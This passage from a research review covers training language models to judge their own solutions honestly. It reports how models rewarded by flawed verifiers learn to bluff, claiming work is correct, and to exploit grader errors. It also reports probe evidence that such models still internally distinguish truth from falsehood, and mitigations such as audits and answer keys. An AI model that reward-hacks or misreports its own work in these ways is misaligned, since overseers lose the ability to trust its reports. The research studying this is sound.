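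At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker became less honest at first, then recovered to between 68% and 85% honest answers, while all four lottery runs collapsed. The runs with the checker recovered because it gave the model a reason to write better lists, and the model improved before it had stopped trying. Its success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which lifted the ratio above 1. In the DeepSeek example, practice could similarly raise c from 0.6 to 0.7 and the ratio from 0.9 to 1.05. Practice can't keep the model honest when the verifier passes the flawed proof 80% of the time, because the ratio stays at 0.25 even with perfect critiques.

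Training on correct programs also makes bluffing more common at first. On those programs "correct" is the right answer, and rewarding it there makes the model more likely to give the same answer about buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov's full condition for a training step to increase honesty is:

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate on cases where the model still gives both answers, and κ measures the pull from the correct programs. At a ratio of 1.25, the code models' honesty fell nearly to zero before it began to recover. The pull weakens once the model has settled on its answers to the correct programs. Proof training has a similar pull, because the model is rewarded for giving itself a score of 1 on every sound proof that the verifier accepts.

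Rewarding honest reports much more heavily causes the opposite problem. At a reward ratio of 3, two code models labeled correct programs as correct only 45% and 52% of the time after 100 steps. A proof model with this problem would report more issues that don't exist, a risk that DeepSeek's meta-verifier reduces.

A better approach was to first reward the model only for valid evidence, then lower the reward for honesty. On the harder logic problems, three runs with this schedule ended with 78–82% honest answers, while runs that used the lower reward from the start ended with 20–47%. A developer could try something similar by first training the generator to report gaps that experts have already located.

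The study also tested whether the bluffing models could still tell true from false. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to distinguish between statements that followed logically and statements that didn't. They then applied the same probe to ten models whose honesty had collapsed on the easier logic problems. Given one statement of each kind, the probe still ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time.

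The models had come to give false answers, but a probe could still detect the distinction between true and false inside them. The human-simulator problem concerns this kind of hidden knowledge. The probe result doesn't prove that the models used this information when they answered, because a probe can detect information that doesn't affect the output. A model may also not represent a subtle gap in an olympiad proof as clearly as it represents this distinction.

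### Training self-checks on true answers

When training uses an answer key instead of a grader, the reward no longer favours copying a grader's mistakes. In Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, the model solves a mathematics problem, a program compares its final answer with the reference answer, and the model earns reward for correctly judging whether its solution was right. Each training batch contains equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model that always claims success would judge only half of them correctly.

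The team tested the trained models on solutions written by another model. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments:

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve problems | Trained to judge its solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 45.58 | 45.95 | 62.31 |
| 3 billion | 59.82 | 55.19 | 65.69 |
| 7 billion | 64.46 | 68.84 | 69.50 |

The smallest model gained the most from training on judgment, while for the largest it was barely better than training on solving. The models trained only to judge became about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them, and used fewer words. Rewarding accurate self-checks therefore didn't weaken these models' ability to solve problems.

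The answer key contains only final answers, so the model still earns reward for approving a flawed argument that reaches the right number. Chen and colleagues also discarded problems on which every attempt failed, where an honest self-score would be most useful to someone reading a proof.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, used reference solutions to teach a verifier to locate errors. A model that can't find a flaw alone can often find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution. They gave one copy of the verifier the reference solution and trained another copy, which didn't have it, to produce the same critiques. They also rewarded the second copy for verdicts that matched the true final answer.

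They tested the verifier in a loop of up to 20 rounds, in which it criticised a solution and the generator revised it. With an untrained verifier, its scores rose from round to round while the accuracy of the solutions stagnated. This weakens the evidence from DeepSeek's shortlist study, in which the verifier's average score also rose as the generator made more revisions. Accuracy on hard problems reached 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. When the two verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, those the trained one accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct.

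Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped very little. Adding a reward from a meta-verifier (a model that grades the verifier's critiques), as DeepSeek did, also had little effect. This was only a rough test of DeepSeek's method, because Wu and Raghunathan didn't have the company's meta-verifier and used GPT-5.2 instead.

They then trained a generator that received the verifier's critiques but earned reward only if its final answer was correct. On hard problems, its accuracy on the first attempt, before any critique, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. A false critique could mislead this generator, but agreeing with it earned no reward. This setup is hard to use in proof training when there is no final answer to check. The verifier's training method is easier to adapt, since many training problems have a known proof.

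### Conditions that favoured truth and imitation

The experiments differ too much for their numbers to be comparable, but their outcomes follow some common lines:

| Condition | Where truth did better | Where imitation or exploitation did better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor's errors | Hard for the student to predict | Easy to simulate, or always in the same place |
| Ranking of answers | Mostly right, even when scores were too low | Wrong answers scored as high as correct ones, or higher |
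| Habits before reinforcement learning | Few claims of having met the criteria | Copied hints, or imitation of a teacher's complete answers |
| Reward for honest reports | Higher than for bluffing, or close enough for practice to close the gap | Much lower than for bluffing, or unrelated to the quality of the evidence |
| True labels during training | Answer keys, reference solutions or audits | None |

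True labels had the clearest effect. In the digit task, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised final correctness from 2.2% to 95.2%, with the same flawed verifier in place. The effects of the other conditions are harder to separate. For example, the experiments with the harmless language-model judge and the judge that rewarded empty claims differed in the task, the judge and the student's earlier training, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

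The evidence on model ability is mixed. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. Arunkumar and colleagues found that padding did almost no damage when they started with a weak version of the model Phi-3.5-mini. When they prepared the model more, raising its starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, the damage grew from 0.017 to 0.087.

A difference in training could explain this. The students in the older study learned from a fixed set of labels, and greater ability helped them avoid copying the labels' mistakes. The model that explained policies wrote its own answers and earned reward for any that the verifier overrated, so greater ability could also help it produce such answers. Proof self-grading combines both situations, because the generator learns its self-scores from the verifier's labels and also writes the proofs that the verifier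 labels.
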